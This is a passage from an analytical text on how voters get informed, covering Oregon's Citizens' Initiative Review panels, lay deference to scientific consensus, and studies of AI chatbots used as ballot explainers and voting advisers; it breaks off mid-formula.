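Oregon's legislature authorised a trial of the Citizens' Initiative Review in 2009 and made it permanent in 2011. Under the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum*, a state commission chooses one or more initiatives, considering what they would cost and whether they amend the constitution. For each one, it recruits 18 to 24 voters by random sampling and tries to match the electorate on place of residence, party, voting history and age. Panelists' daily pay depends on the state's average wage, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*. They meet for three to five consecutive days, and supporters and opponents get equal time unless a majority of the panel decides otherwise.

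*Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, by Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, follows the two 24-member panels of 2012. One studied Measure 85, which would spend corporate tax refunds on schools, and the other studied Measure 82, which would allow private casinos. On Monday the panelists learned about the process and the measure. On Tuesday advocates for and against the measure presented their cases and rebutted each other. On Wednesday the panelists heard witnesses they had chosen from a list that the organisers and advocates had drawn up together. On Thursday the advocates spoke again, and the panelists then started drafting their findings. On Friday the panelists wrote arguments for and against the measure, reviewed the whole statement and held a press conference.

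The statement fills about a page of the pamphlet. Current law allows up to 250 words each for the key findings, the case for the measure and the case against it. Advocates from both sides can comment on the drafts. The casino panel's first finding was that economists disagreed about the long-term effects of private casinos. Seventeen of its 24 members opposed the measure, partly because the people who wrote it stood to make large profits.

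### The panel as an adviser

In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, a good adviser shares the voter's interests and knows which option is better for her. Most endorsements give voters some idea of the endorser's interests but very little of what the endorser knows. The review is unusual because voters can know roughly how the panelists learned about the measure, even if they have never heard of them.

The panelists also have no campaign to win. The commission can't accept money from political committees or from company or union treasuries, and it must publish the name of anyone who gives more than $100 in a year. Panelists can question both sides and ask neutral witnesses who is right, whereas the students in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment had to choose between two rival experts on the spot.

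It is harder to guarantee that the panel shares a voter's interests, because a panel that resembles Oregon as a whole may not resemble that voter. If a measure helps renters and hurts homeowners, a renter may learn more from a tenants' union than from a panel full of homeowners. The panel should be more useful when people want similar things but disagree about what a measure would do than when they disagree about values.

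Twenty-four people is also a small sample. Suppose Oregonians would split evenly on a measure after a week of study. A random panel of 24 would still produce a majority of at least 13 to 11 for one side 84 percent of the time. So a 2010 panel's 13 to 11 vote for medical marijuana dispensaries was almost no evidence of what an informed public would want. An evenly divided public would produce a split of 21 to 3 or wider in only about one in 3,600 panels.

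This calculation is too generous, because it treats the panelists as independent even though they spent days together listening to the same witnesses. On the day the Measure 85 panel began drafting, nine of its 24 members said they had at least occasionally felt pressure to agree with something they weren't sure about. A second panel with different witnesses might have reached a different conclusion.

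### Measure 73

The 21 to 3 vote actually happened, in the first review, which was of Measure 73. The measure proposed raising the minimum sentence for certain repeated sex crimes to 25 years and setting a 90-day minimum for some repeat drunk drivers. Public support in September 2010 was between 67 and 73 percent, according to *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making* (Gastil, 2017).

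The measure's supporters brought crime victims to testify, and then its opponents did the same. Panelists grew more sceptical as the supporters' evidence turned out to be weak. The supporters threatened to walk out, and in their final rebuttal they told the panelists that the issue was too complex for them, even though they were about to ask the whole state to vote on it. The panel wrote that longer mandatory sentences had little or no deterrent effect and that the measure would cost $238 million over ten years. It also warned of consequences the supporters hadn't fully considered, such as how the measure would treat sexting.

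Shortly before the election, Gastil and colleagues ran an online experiment with 431 Oregonians who hadn't yet voted or read the pamphlet. They randomly assigned each person to read the panel's statement, the official summary and fiscal statements, a bland letter about the pamphlet, or nothing. Of those who read the panel's statement, 40.5 percent planned to vote yes, compared with 66 to 69 percent in each of the other three groups.

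Many of the participants had also given their opinion in August. Among those who were undecided then, 78 percent of the people who read the panel's statement ended up against the measure, compared with 47 percent in the other groups. The statement also changed the minds of some supporters. Of those who read it, 71 percent still supported the measure, compared with 88 percent in the other groups. These subgroups must have been small, since each of the four groups had only about 108 people, but the overall difference is too large to attribute to chance.

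Measure 73 still passed with 57 percent of the vote. Taken at face value, the experiment implies that it would have failed if everyone had read the panel's statement. Real voters also see advertisements and talk to their friends, so the effect outside a survey was probably smaller. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018) also reports a telephone survey, in which people who had read the statement were more likely to oppose the measure. But these people had chosen to read it, and the survey produced "some mixed findings".

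Gastil says nobody can really know whether the readers voted better, because a democracy has no neutral judge of that. This seems too pessimistic by Lupia's standard of competence, because the panelists' votes are a rough guide to how readers would vote if they knew more. Only 3 of 24 panelists (12.5 percent) supported the measure after five days of study, so reading one page moved voters about halfway from the usual level of support to the panel's. This is encouraging if the panel heard a fair case from both sides.

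### What readers learn

In the 2012 experiment, Knobloch and colleagues assigned 400 Oregon voters to read the panel's statement on Measure 85, the paid arguments for and against it, the official explanatory and fiscal statements, or nothing, and then asked them ten factual questions. People who read the panel's statement got about four right. That is a low score for people who had just read a page on the subject, but it was twice the score of those who read nothing and higher than that of either other group. They were also more confident in their correct answers.

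*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined survey experiments on thirteen reviews in five states between 2010 and 2018. In these experiments, 10,872 registered voters judged whether claims about the measures were true or false. Voters who hadn't read the panel's statement were right 44 percent of the time. The paper reports about 60 percent for those who had read it, but it also describes the gain as about 10 percentage points, which would make the figure 54 percent. The smaller gain better fits the paper's statistical model, which estimates that reading the statement raised the odds of a better answer by 45 percent. That would raise 44 percent to about 53.

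People who read only the statement were also right more often than people who read only the official voter guide, by 50 percent to 44 percent on the measures that allowed a comparison. In another comparison, adding the statement to the guide raised accuracy from 49 to about 60 percent. Official guides often use technical language, and their writers have to stay so neutral that they may leave out what voters most need to know.

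Some claims were much easier to teach than others. Of the 69 claims with enough responses to analyse separately, readers did significantly better on 33 and significantly worse on three. After a correction for testing multiple claims, 21 of the gains and none of the losses remained significant. Democrats and Republicans learned about equally, which is encouraging because partisans in other experiments readily adopted their party's view of a policy.

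Gastil, who proposed the original idea, also helped write up all of these experiments. Wubbold (2018), in *Evaluating the Impact of Oregon's Citizen Initiative Review (CIR) on Voter Decisions*, reviewed data from five studies and reached a favourable conclusion, but an independent experiment would be more useful than another review of existing data.

### Facts or a verdict

A voter can read the panel's findings and make up her own mind, or she can see that 21 of its 24 members voted no and do the same. In the second case she is relying on an endorsement, though an unusually careful one, and she may learn nothing about sentencing.

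Gastil thinks voters mostly read past the panel's vote to the substance of its statement, and so calls the review "not so much a voting cue as a voting aid". The knowledge tests support this up to a point, since people who looked only at the vote wouldn't have learned the facts. The statements also contain more than the vote. The Measure 85 panel voted 19 to 5 in favour, but its first finding was that the legislature could take other money away from schools, so the measure didn't guarantee them more money.

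Measure 73 fits this account less well. Reading the statement cut support by more than 25 points, yet its review was the only one of the thirteen in the 2023 test that produced no gain in knowledge. The 2018 article did report an effect on knowledge, so the result may depend on how researchers score the answers. Readers could have changed their votes because of the panel's arguments, facts the questions didn't cover, or the panel's own "no" vote. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it showed readers the whole page at once.

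Researchers could test whether the facts changed people's votes by showing some voters only the panel's vote and others only its findings. Until someone does this, the data show only that panels can teach people facts and that one panel changed a lot of votes. Following the panel's vote and learning from its findings may not be fully separate, though. In the 2023 test, people learned more from the statements if they had more faith in ordinary citizens' ability to solve problems by talking, so even a reader who only wants facts has to decide whether to believe the panel.

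Oregon could make it harder for voters to follow a panel's verdict alone. Its law lets a panel print how many members agreed with the findings, but doesn't require it to print how many supported the measure. Leaving out the number of supporters would push voters to read the findings, but it would also hide useful information from people who will never read them.

### How many voters it reaches

About 40 percent of Oregon voters had heard of the review by the 2010 election, and 52 percent had by the 2012 election. Among people who voted in 2012, 44 percent said they had read the statement on Measure 85, and 53 percent said they had read the one on Measure 82. About two thirds of readers found the statements helpful. Thirty-six percent said they trusted the review a lot or completely, and 54 percent said they trusted it a little, about the same as for the official parts of the pamphlet.

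These figures are impressive for a page of policy analysis, but probably too high. *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a slide presentation on the Oregon panels, gives response rates of 9 percent for the 2010 telephone survey and 4 percent for the 2012 one. People who agree to a telephone interview about ballot measures are more likely than others to read about them, and some people say they have read things they haven't. Even by the survey's figures, about half of voters didn't read either statement.

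### Witnesses, statements and money

A panel can only judge the case it hears. The petitioners choose two people to speak for their measure, and the commission chooses two to speak against it. If the supporters' advocates are poor, a good measure may lose, and voters reading the pamphlet would not know why. This could have happened with Measure 73, although its supporters may just have had a weak case. After 2012, Knobloch and colleagues recommended better preparation for advocates and witnesses, and training for panelists in evaluating evidence.

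The same researchers checked the two 2012 statements and found that testimony, documents or the text of the measures supported all of the key findings. They criticised only one sentence, a muddled claim that a social "impact" was "at risk". This suggests the panelists were honest and careful, but a finding that matches the testimony can still be wrong if the witness was mistaken.

Money has been a more persistent problem. According to a budget document from the Oregon Legislature, the commission has no permanent staff, gets no money from the state's General Fund, and depends on a private nonprofit, Healthy Democracy Oregon, to raise donations. If the commission doesn't have enough money four months before an election, the law forbids it to hold reviews. The ban on union and corporate money protects the panel's independence but rules out some of the most likely donors.

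Oregon legislators have tried both to rescue the commission and to get rid of it. *Senate Bill 755* (2019) would have set up an endowment, while a later bill would have abolished the commission. *House Bill 4095* (2026) would only have moved the commission's money to a separate fund in the state treasury.

The review remains part of Oregon law, but it had no initiatives to review in November 2026 because none qualified for the ballot, for the first time since 1966 (News From The States, 2026). OPB's *Nearly every proposed Oregon initiative won't make it onto the November ballot* (2026) described petitioners running out of time, volunteers and money. The panels may have stopped meeting well before that. Gastil and colleagues say their 2023 data include every review, and the latest are from 2018.

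Reformers have also run trials in Arizona, California, Colorado and Massachusetts, and in Finland and Switzerland. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, lists a panel in the Swiss city of Sion as the country's first experiment with the Oregon model. Switzerland is a particularly good place to test the model because voters there already have good party cues, whereas in Oregon the panel's findings competed mostly with advertisements. A Swiss panel would show whether such findings add anything to party cues.

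### Panels that use AI

A panel's week is expensive, and members spend much of it absorbing documents, so organisers have begun to try AI. In winter 2025, a Finnish citizens' assembly on energy consumption tested ways of using generative AI to support its written statement. *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, lists tasks where AI could help, including formulating questions for experts and summarising, prioritising and editing arguments. An Oregon panel does similar work, although the Finnish assembly wasn't reviewing a ballot measure.

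*AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) compared two groups of residents in Kirklees, in the north of England. One group of 14 spent about three hours in April 2026 developing local climate proposals without AI. A week later, the other group of 15 did the same with an AI assistant, which drew on scientific reports and council documents that the researchers had selected. Facilitators typed in the residents' questions and read out the answers.

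Two council officers and an academic then scored the proposals without knowing which group had written them. On average, they rated the AI group's proposals about 37 percent higher for overall quality. One officer, for example, gave them 6.7 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the other group. The main difference was that the AI group produced few very bad proposals. It also produced fewer proposals, 18 compared with 24, because using the assistant slowed the discussion.

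The study had only one group with AI and one without, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to AI. The researchers' significance tests treat the 42 proposals as independent, but the same few tables of people wrote all of them, so one unusually good table could have raised several scores. The group with AI may also have done better because it spent longer on each proposal. Residents who used AI didn't clearly learn more, either. Self-assessed knowledge of climate change rose on average in both groups, but it fell for some people who used the assistant. The facilitators also worried that residents might come to undervalue their own experience.

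A facilitator read out one answer that described the neighbourhood of Ravensthorpe as a suburb and, a few sentences later, as a rural area. The residents could easily spot the contradiction, but they would have had much more trouble spotting a mistake about flood risk, which the answer also discussed.

In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) suggest judging AI tools for citizen panels by what people can still do once the tool is gone. They approve of AI that turns a dense briefing into a podcast or sorts the panelists' own questions for experts, because the panelists still have to weigh the evidence. They object to AI that weighs competing views for them or hands them a conclusion. They acknowledge that their argument rests mostly on reasoning about how people learn, since few of these tools have been properly tested. They leave open the harder case where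 AI helps a panel reach a better recommendation that its members understand but couldn't have produced themselves.

For voters who will only read the panel's page, the accuracy of the briefing may matter more than what the panelists can do afterwards. An error in an AI briefing reaches all 24 panelists, and their discussion won't correct it if they have no other source. Oregon's rules provide some protection, because advocates from both sides comment on the draft findings. These advocates have strong reason to look for mistakes that hurt their own side, but much less reason to look for mistakes that affect neither.

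## Public deference to scientific consensus

Oregon's panelists can question their witnesses for days, but a voter at home usually learns only what the experts concluded. Suppose a ballot measure would tax carbon emissions, and the voter doesn't know whether human activity is warming the climate. She can't check a climate model, but she may be able to find out who has studied the question and whether they agree. If nearly all of them do, she has a reason to accept their answer without understanding how they reached it.

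Unlike most endorsements, a scientific consensus gives a voter information mainly about k, the chance that the adviser knows the answer. It also concerns a fact relevant to the measure rather than the measure itself.

### How a layperson can judge experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers someone who has no usable opinion of her own and hears two experts contradict each other. She could look at their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes criteria that anyone with a high school education and web access could use. They cover expertise, honesty, willingness to answer criticism, and whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson applied them to human-caused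 warming, relying mostly on Wikipedia, and our voter could do the same before deciding on the carbon tax.

Anderson ranks people's expertise on eight levels, from laypeople to leaders of the field. The ranking gives little weight to a doctorate in an unrelated science and much more to regular publication on the subject. By this standard, the Oregon Petition is weak evidence against the consensus. Of its 31,072 claimed signers, only 3,697 said they had degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign.

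Signs of dishonesty include faked data, misleading statistics and conflicts of interest. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of reports funded by nonprofits but only 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may also pick more promising drugs to study, so bias needn't explain the whole gap. Anderson found that a prominent website sceptical of global warming got its money from a think tank that promotes business interests.

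Laypeople can rarely judge the arguments themselves, but Goldman suggests they can notice when only one of two experts answers the other's points. Fluency is a much poorer guide, because a well-coached witness can sound better informed than she is. Anderson similarly distrusts people who repeat a publicly refuted claim without answering the refutation. In 2003, for example, critics attacked a reconstruction of temperatures over the past thousand years. The US National Academy of Sciences found errors in it but confirmed the main result, and one of the original researchers corrected the errors and published new work. The critics kept alleging fraud in the original 1998 paper. A voter can see which side responded to criticism even if she can't follow the statistics.

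Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Voters often can't use this test on policy questions. Climate forecasts take decades to check, and nobody may ever establish how much a particular tax changed emissions.

Anderson checks whether experts agree by looking at reviews of the research, surveys of specialists and statements by scientific academies. All of these supported the conclusion that humans are causing global warming. In one review, 75 percent of papers endorsed that conclusion or took it for granted, 25 percent took no position and none rejected it. In a survey of climatologists actively publishing on the subject, 97 percent agreed that human activity was a significant contributor to warming.

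Our voter can therefore be confident about the warming, but this case is unusually easy. Economists disagreed about California's billionaire tax, for example. When experts disagree, Anderson advises suspending judgement, which a voter can do only by skipping the measure or deciding on other grounds. The method also takes some background knowledge, such as which journals are serious, and time that, by Downs's argument, most voters won't spend. Anderson concedes that millions of Americans never investigate what the media tell them. So most people will know about a consensus only if someone reports it to them.

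### When agreement is good evidence

Counting experts can mislead even when each of them is competent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if he is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion, just as extra voters add none when they all follow one adviser.

Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both accept a claim H. The voter should multiply her odds on H by

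When two scientists, X and Y, both accept a hypothesis H, the strength of their agreement as evidence for H is [P(X accepts H, if H is true) / P(X accepts H, if H is false)] × [P(Y accepts H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y accepts H, if X does and H is false)]. The first factor measures the evidence from X's acceptance, and the second measures what Y's acceptance adds. If X's acceptance makes Y equally likely to accept H whether H is true or false, the second factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

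The first ratio measures how much X's opinion is worth, and the second measures what Y's agreement adds. If Y always copies X, the second ratio is 1. It is also 1 if Y copies X only 40 percent of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right.

Suppose the voter starts at even odds on H and X is right 80 percent of the time, whether H is true or false. X's opinion raises her confidence in H to 80 percent. If Y is just as accurate and works independently, Y's agreement raises it to 94 percent. If Y agrees with X 90 percent of the time when X is right and 60 percent of the time when X is wrong, her confidence rises only to 86 percent.

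Experts can read each other's work and still be independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence. A scientist who looks for flaws in a colleague's argument and finds none adds evidence for it, because she might have found one. Anderson makes the related point that a consensus is robust when researchers using different methods and kinds of evidence reach the same conclusion.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady says that opinions can have some value even when they aren't independent. One reason to agree with him is that people choose whom to follow. If a hundred good doctors defer to the same kidney specialist, a patient learns from their choice that she is probably reliable. But this is evidence about her general reliability, and if the doctors repeat her latest diagnosis without checking it, the patient still has only one independent diagnosis.

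Experts who never copy each other can still make the same mistake because they have the same training, data or funding. Goldman warns that a whole field might exaggerate its findings to attract money, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Specialists who all consulted the same AI model, or approved AI analysis they couldn't check, could also agree for reasons unrelated to the truth.

A further difficulty is that expert meetings organised to reach agreement may achieve only the appearance of consensus, as Stegenga (2014) notes in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*. Stegenga proposes that these meetings should consider all the available evidence and narrow the differences between experts' assessments. A joint statement is more informative if readers can also see what the participants thought before they met.

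### What happens when people hear about a consensus

The psychologist Sander van der Linden (2021) defends the gateway belief model. In this model, people who learn that scientists agree on a fact raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. This makes them more likely to accept the fact themselves and to worry about it, and these changes increase their support for public action.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested these steps on 10,527 people. Participants initially underestimated the 97 percent consensus on human-caused warming by an average of 12 percentage points. Some then read about the consensus, while a control group read something else. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change,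 genetically modified food and vaccination. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | 27-country test | 43 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Belief in the facts | 0.06 (climate change is real), 0.10 (humans cause it) | 0.12 |
| Worry | 0.05 | – |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | – |

If answers follow a bell curve, the effect of 0.47 on perceived consensus moves the average person to the 68th percentile of the control group. The effect of 0.10 on personal beliefs moves that person to the 54th percentile, and the effect of 0.02 on policy views to the 51st. So people readily accept that scientists agree, but they change their own beliefs only a little and their policy views hardly at all. Even the effect on perceived consensus may partly reflect memory, since participants had just read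 the figure they were then asked to estimate.

Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence that the consensus message had no direct effect on support for action, but they can't rule out a very small one. Their participants weren't typical of their countries. More than two thirds had a university degree, and on average they already thought that about 85 percent of climate scientists agreed. The message might have a larger effect on people who know less about the consensus, and it did correct the estimates of such participants more. Adding that 88 percent of experts consider climate change a crisis didn't further increase worry or support for action.

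There is stronger evidence that messages about scientific consensus change people's beliefs than that they do so by changing how much consensus people perceive. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment on climate change and genetically modified food. In the climate part, some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists agreed and others that 63 percent did. Because the researchers assigned these messages at random, they could measure the messages' effects. But they couldn't also assign what people concluded about the consensus, so a message could change beliefs in some other way, for example by reminding people of arguments they already knew.

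In a real campaign, the other side would respond to a consensus message. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports that the message's benefit largely disappeared when people also saw a real petition denying the consensus. Warning people about such misinformation preserved up to two thirds of the effect. It may also help to first teach people why scientific agreement is informative and how to recognise it. *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus* (Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which this corrected more false beliefs about genetically engineered food than reporting the consensus alone, but it may not work for climate change.

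### Who counts as an expert

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) argue in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* that people judge who is an expert partly by whether the expert's conclusions suit their values. Participants saw photographs and impressive academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author said that warming was a serious risk, 89 percent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23 percent of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the author said the risk was low, 51 percent of the first group and 86 percent of the second agreed.

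These results are a problem for Anderson, who reports them and accepts that many people who could judge experts well aren't inclined to do so. People are supposed to use experts' credentials to decide what to believe about the climate, but here they seem to have judged the credentials by what they already believed.

Doubting an expert because of his conclusion could sometimes be reasonable. If a well-qualified plumber told you that water runs uphill, you would doubt the plumber. Someone with good evidence about climate change can also doubt an author who contradicts it. But this defence applies only to people who have such evidence, and Goldman's tests are for people who don't. If a person is confident in her view because she dislikes regulation, that confidence is not evidence about the author's competence.

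More encouragingly, people seem to respond differently to a whole profession than to one author. In the 27-country test, right-leaning participants and those with less trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates of the consensus at least as much as others did, probably because their initial estimates were less accurate. They could accept the figure even if they disliked its implications.

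Researchers have argued about whether consensus messages anger conservatives and make them less likely to accept the consensus. Some experiments found that Republicans felt manipulated or argued back, while van der Linden and colleagues disputed how strong the evidence was. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 American samples totaling 19,200 participants. The average effect on climate attitudes, including beliefs and policy support, was 0.09 standard deviations. It was 0.11 for liberals and 0.06 for conservatives, a difference that could be due to chance. These results show no sign that the messages backfire, but the effect on conservatives is small and only borderline significant.

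Consensus among economists seems to influence the public less than one might expect. In *Economists and public opinion*, Johnston and Ballard (2016) told Americans what economists thought about five policy issues and found small to moderate changes in opinion. Respondents changed their views more when told that the same consensus came from a general sample of the public. Their trust in economists was lukewarm. Opinions changed more on technical issues than on symbolic ones, where people used their judgements of economists to reinforce what they already thought.

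It is odd that agreement among ordinary people has a stronger effect than agreement among economists if voters mainly want expertise. It makes more sense if voters care whether a source shares their interests, because they may expect that more of other citizens than of economists. Oregon's panels are meant to offer both expertise and shared interests.

Economists Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the public's answers with those of an expert panel on 19 questions. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the two groups' rates of agreement with the statements differed by 35 percentage points on average. Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* adds that the public differed most from economists on the questions where economists agreed most with each other. Gordon and Dahl's *Views among Economists* found that members of a distinguished panel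 agreed most where the research literature was large. This suggests that evidence leads economists to agree, though a large literature can also spread shared assumptions.

General distrust of science is probably not the main obstacle to public deference to scientific consensus. In a study published in 2025, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries and found that trust in scientists averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 78 percent of respondents considered scientists qualified, but only 57 percent considered them honest and 56 percent thought they cared about people's well-being.

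Philosophers disagree about whether public trust is part of what gives experts their authority. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik hold that it is, while Watson (2025) objects to their account and doubts that transparency is enough to produce trust. On any of these views, trusting experts helps a voter only if the experts are right.

### From an agreed fact to a vote

Even a voter who accepts the consensus on warming could sensibly oppose the carbon tax. She may think that the tax is too high, that it falls too heavily on people who drive to work, or that one state's emissions make too little difference. Scientists can estimate some of these effects, but, as Anderson says, they have no special expertise in the value judgements.

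Suppose a voter thinks the tax would be worth $500 to her if humans are causing the warming and would cost her $300 if they aren't. She should vote yes if she puts the chance of human causation above 37.5 percent. A message that raises her estimate from 80 to 90 percent doesn't change her vote. Her neighbour thinks the tax would leave him $100 worse off even if humans are responsible, so no amount of agreement about the cause should make him vote yes. The message changes only the votes of people whose estimates it moves past the point where the tax becomes worthwhile to them.

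This may be one reason support for action moves so little in the experiments. The consensus message could still correct a voter who opposes the tax only because she thinks warming is natural. It may also have more influence on choices that follow more directly from the facts. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* describes a large Czech field study in which more people got vaccinated against COVID-19 after learning that doctors widely trusted the vaccines. Most people already wanted to avoid the disease, so they mainly needed to know whether the vaccine was safe and effective.

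In *The Consensus Rule*, the law professor Edward Cheng proposes that courts ask jurors whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, instead of whether it does. This would suit a factual question in a trial, and a voter guide could similarly report whether specialists agree about a measure's likely effects. But voters also have to decide whether those effects are worth having. The Richmond Fed notes that two economists can expect the same result from a policy and disagree about whether it is desirable, and that the public often doesn't separate the two kinds of judgement. If a guide said only that most economists supported the carbon tax, voters couldn't tell how much of that support came from their forecasts and how much from their views about who should pay.

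## Chatbots as voting advisers

A voter can ask a chatbot what economists expect a carbon tax to do, not just whether they favour it. She can also photograph her whole ballot and ask how to vote. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, did this before the 2026 primary, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026). Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, declined to answer at first. When Taylor asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and help with voting strategically, Claude linked to voter guides, described the races and advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass.

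Taylor was still relying on cues. She had chosen to trust progressive groups, and the chatbot saved her the work of finding their recommendations. But it also gave her strategic advice that she could not easily check. A chatbot that only explains official material leaves the decision to the voter, but if it recommends a vote, the voter needs to know whether it is well informed and whose interests it serves, as with any other adviser.

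### How many voters ask

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults on 12–18 October 2026, 8 percent said they were using AI chatbots to find information about that year's elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) lists candidates' positions and fact-checking among the most common purposes. On 5–10 May, Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates. According to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 58 percent were very unlikely to use a chatbot and 15 percent were very or somewhat likely to. Among voters under 35, 21 percent were likely to use one, compared with 8 percent of those over 65.

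Pew asked all adults what they were doing, while Change Research asked registered voters what they expected to do, so the two results don't mean that use fell between May and October. Both surveys were taken before election day, so they can't show how many people voted as a chatbot advised. They may also understate exposure to AI, because 62 percent of respondents in the May poll expected to use Google Search, which often puts an AI summary above its results.

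Political use looks much rarer in companies' own records. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. But these are percentages of conversations, so someone who uses Claude every day at work and asks about her ballot once adds very little to them. Use also rises near an election. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that the share of conversations that were political rose by about 20 percent in states with May primaries.

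### Explaining the official guide

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot that explained ballot measures without recommending a vote. Before the November 2024 election, they recruited 1,463 Californians online and assigned each person one of three measures. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage, Proposition 33 would have allowed more rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half got the official voter guide as a web page, and the other half got BallotBot, which answered questions using passages it looked up in the same guide.

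Participants kept their source open while they answered five multiple-choice questions, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two were basic questions, answered on the first page or two of the guide, and three were in-depth questions answered further on.

| Outcome | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions right | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions right | 76% | 89% |
| Seconds per basic question | 53 | 58 |
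| Seconds per in-depth question | 68 | 61 |
| Quiz a week later, without the source | 66% | 66% |

BallotBot improved in-depth answers by 18 percent and cut the error rate by more than half. It made no significant difference to accuracy on basic questions, presumably because those answers were already easy to find in the guide.

The quiz partly measured the chatbot's ability to find answers rather than people's understanding, because participants pasted in the survey question for about a third of their queries. This may be why the advantage had disappeared a week later, when 1,169 of them took another quiz without the guide or the chatbot. A voter who can ask the chatbot again while filling in her ballot doesn't need to remember the details, unless she wants to explain her vote afterwards.

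BallotBot also roughly halved overconfidence on in-depth questions, meaning people were less often sure of a wrong answer. Ash and colleagues conclude that people had become better at judging their own performance. But wrong answers fell by about the same proportion, so a simpler explanation is that people had fewer mistakes to be confident about. Their average confidence didn't change.

The chatbot may have made people more curious. Participants who had it spent 80 percent longer looking for answers to questions they had written themselves, although they were no more likely to find them, so some of that time may have been wasted. Twelve percent of them also looked up a measure they hadn't been assigned, compared with 7 percent of the other participants. People who knew little about their measure asked for about 14 percent less money to answer another question if they had used BallotBot,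 but only when the researchers had told them their quiz score. If this result holds up, chatbots could make studying a measure less of a burden for the people who find it hardest.

Some participants went back to their source during the week before the second quiz. Those who returned to BallotBot scored 9 percentage points higher than BallotBot users who didn't, while those who returned to the guide wrote better explanations of how they planned to vote. The researchers hadn't assigned anyone to go back, so both results may have arisen because keener participants chose to. Still, a chatbot is plausibly better for finding a particular fact, and reading the arguments for learning to give reasons.

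Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on votes, but they could easily have missed one because only 913 people completed the survey after the election. BallotBot users were 1 percentage point more likely to report voting yes on Proposition 32 and 9 points more likely on each of the other two propositions, with margins of error of 11 to 13 points. The yes vote is also a poor measure of whether the chatbot helped, because if it corrected some voters toward yes and others toward no, the changes would cancel out.

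BallotBot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024 that is far weaker than the chatbots voters could use in 2026. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still miss whatever the guide left out, such as the utilities' role in the 2008 campaign against Proposition 7.

A second experiment, also in 2024, came closer to measuring competent voting. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a test in which 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used either a chatbot based on Ballotpedia's data or whatever source of election information they preferred. Those who used the chatbot chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences, reported a stronger intention to vote and felt less hostile towards the other party. They also rated the chatbot as accurate and unbiased, but these ratings show only that they trusted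 it.

### Recommending a vote

Websites called voting advice applications have recommended parties to voters for about twenty years. A user answers questions about policy, and the site shows which parties agree with her most. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found in two experiments during the 2024 British election that using one of these sites shifted people's party preferences towards its advice and affected their votes.

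Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested whether an ordinary AI model could do the same job. They used a survey of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Respondents had given their positions, from 1 to 11, on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth, and had rated how important each issue was to them from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and asked which party each person should vote for.

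They judged the advice by its congruence, meaning how closely the recommended party agreed with the voter. For party j, this is

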